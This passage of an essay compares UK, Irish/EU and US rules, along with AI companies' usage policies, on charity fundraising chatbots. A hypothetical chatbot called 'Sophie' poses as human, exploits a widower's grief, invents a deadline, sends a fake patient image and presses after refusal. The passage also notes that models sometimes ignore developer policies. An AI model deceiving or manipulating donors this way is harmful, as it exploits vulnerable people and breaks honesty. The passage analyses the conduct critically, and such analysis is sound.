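The code has gaps because the regulator wrote many of its specific rules for street, doorstep and telephone fundraisers. Collectors on the street or at the door must not be manipulative or try to make people feel guilty, and they can't walk more than three steps beside someone who hasn't stopped. Telephone fundraisers have to check that it is a good time to talk and can't ask for money more than three times in a call. None of these rules covers text conversations. The regulator could reach similar results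 through the general rule against undue pressure, but a charity would have to decide for itself how many times a chatbot can ask for money. The telephone limit of three seems too high for text, because people can reread the first request.

In December 2025 the Fundraising Regulator issued *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, which makes charities responsible for everything their AI produces, including AI that an outside company runs for them. It says they should assess the risks before using a tool and preferably test it on a small scale first. Since nobody can check the replies of chatbots and voicebots before they are given, the regulator asks charities to monitor and audit the conversations instead. This allows for autonomous systems like those some American universities already use, but the guidance doesn't say how many conversations a charity has to review.

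The guidance requires less disclosure than the AI Act. Charities should be more open when the risk of misleading donors is greater, and a published AI policy will sometimes be enough, though few donors read such policies. A chatbot with a human name and a chatty manner creates a clear risk of misleading people, so it should be identified as AI in the conversation, but the regulator leaves that judgment to the charity. The same principle applies to generated images. The code also requires case studies to represent real situations and make any changed details clear, and together they leave little room for an unlabeled photograph of a child who doesn't exist.

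The AI guidance doesn't cover guilt, pressure or vulnerable donors, so a charity that reads nothing else will miss the rules that matter most for a persuasive chatbot.

The fundraising code sets the strictest rules on what fundraisers may say, but it isn't legally binding and carries the weakest penalties. If a charity breaks it, the regulator will probably publish its findings and may ask the charity to stop displaying the Fundraising Badge. This may hurt a charity that depends on its reputation more than a fine would. These penalties won't deter a fraudster raising money for a hospital that doesn't exist, so only the criminal law can deal with that kind of fraud.

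### What AI companies allow

Most charities don't build their own AI, so the company that supplies the model also sets limits. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which calls for Claude to be helpful while "avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. The constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, so the publicity test is part of the model's training.

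A business that uses Claude can give it another name and personality, but Claude shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This is weaker than the European rule because a donor has to think to ask. Businesses also can't use Claude against the interests of the people it talks to, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. Anthropic makes no exception for charities. It distinguishes Claude's own sincere statements from persuasive writing done on request, so a fundraiser has more freedom when she asks Claude to draft an appeal than when she lets it talk to donors.

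OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It generally permits persuasive political writing, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also forbid customers from manipulating people, deceiving them or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and ban political campaigning and lobbying.

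That last ban could rule out even honest persuasion for a good cause. A charity may use OpenAI's models to write an honest donation appeal, but a group that used them to collect signatures for nuclear disarmament could be breaking the rules even if everything it said was true. The ban would apply equally to a petition for more nuclear weapons, so OpenAI avoids having to judge political causes, but it also forbids some persuasion that few people would call manipulative.

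Google comes closest to permitting deception for a good cause. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids fraud, deceptive impersonation and passing off generated content as purely human work in order to deceive. But Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, scientific and similar purposes, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A health agency could try to argue that a deceptive vaccination campaign qualifies, but Google would have to agree. This again raises the problem of who should judge a cause, because the decision would belong to a private company. The policy also doesn't provide for telling the people who receive the messages that Google has made an exception.

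Models don't always follow developers' policies, as the conspiracy theory experiments showed. An exception for good purposes would also be easy to abuse, because a model usually can't check what a customer tells it about a cause or the people it is contacting. The Zurich researchers, for example, falsely told a model that participants had consented.

### One chatbot under all the rules

Suppose the British, Irish and American branches of a children's charity use the same chatbot for text conversations. It texts three 78-year-old widowers, in Leeds, Dublin and San Diego, who each once asked for news of the charity's work and gave their number. The chatbot calls itself Sophie and never mentions AI. When each man hesitates, it tells him that his late wife would have wanted him to help. It gives a false Friday deadline, sends a realistic AI-generated picture of a girl it describes as a patient,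 and asks again after he says no. Each man then gives the equivalent of $40, which he can afford.

| What the chatbot does | Leeds | Dublin (AI Act only) | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts him without his consent | Allowed if he gave his number on or after 5 February 2026 and could opt out | No rule | Federal law probably allows it |
| Poses as a human | Against the regulator's guidance | Forbidden | Outside California's bot law |
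| Uses his wife's death | Breaks the code | Probably escapes Article 5 | Probably lawful |
| Invents a deadline | Breaks the code | Probably escapes Article 5 | Fraud if the charity knew and meant to mislead him |
| Passes off a generated girl as a patient | Breaks the code | Needs a label if it counts as a deepfake | Fraud on the same condition |
| Asks again after he refuses | Breaks the code if it amounts to undue pressure | Probably escapes Article 5 | Probably lawful |

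The man in Leeds has the most grounds for complaint, but the Irish branch faces the largest possible fine, because its chatbot doesn't introduce itself as AI. That is the easiest fault to correct, and the charity could do it in an afternoon. The use of his wife would probably upset the man in San Diego most, but the law addresses it least.

The companies' policies would rule out most of this conversation in all three places. Anthropic forbids creating false urgency, as the invented deadline does, and OpenAI's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities should cover the remark about his wife. But the widower isn't the AI company's customer. He may not know which model the charity uses, and the company might not learn of the conversation unless he complained.

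If the charity fixed everything in the table, its chatbot would say that it is AI, stop when someone refuses, label its pictures and tell only the truth. It could still choose the true and relevant fact that its records suggest is most likely to make each man give. The man in Dublin might hear about a nurse because he once mentioned that his sister was one, while the man in San Diego might hear how little the treatment costs. None of these laws or codes clearly forbids this if the facts give each man a fair picture of the charity. Anthropic's standard might forbid it if the charity would be unwilling to tell the men why they heard different things.
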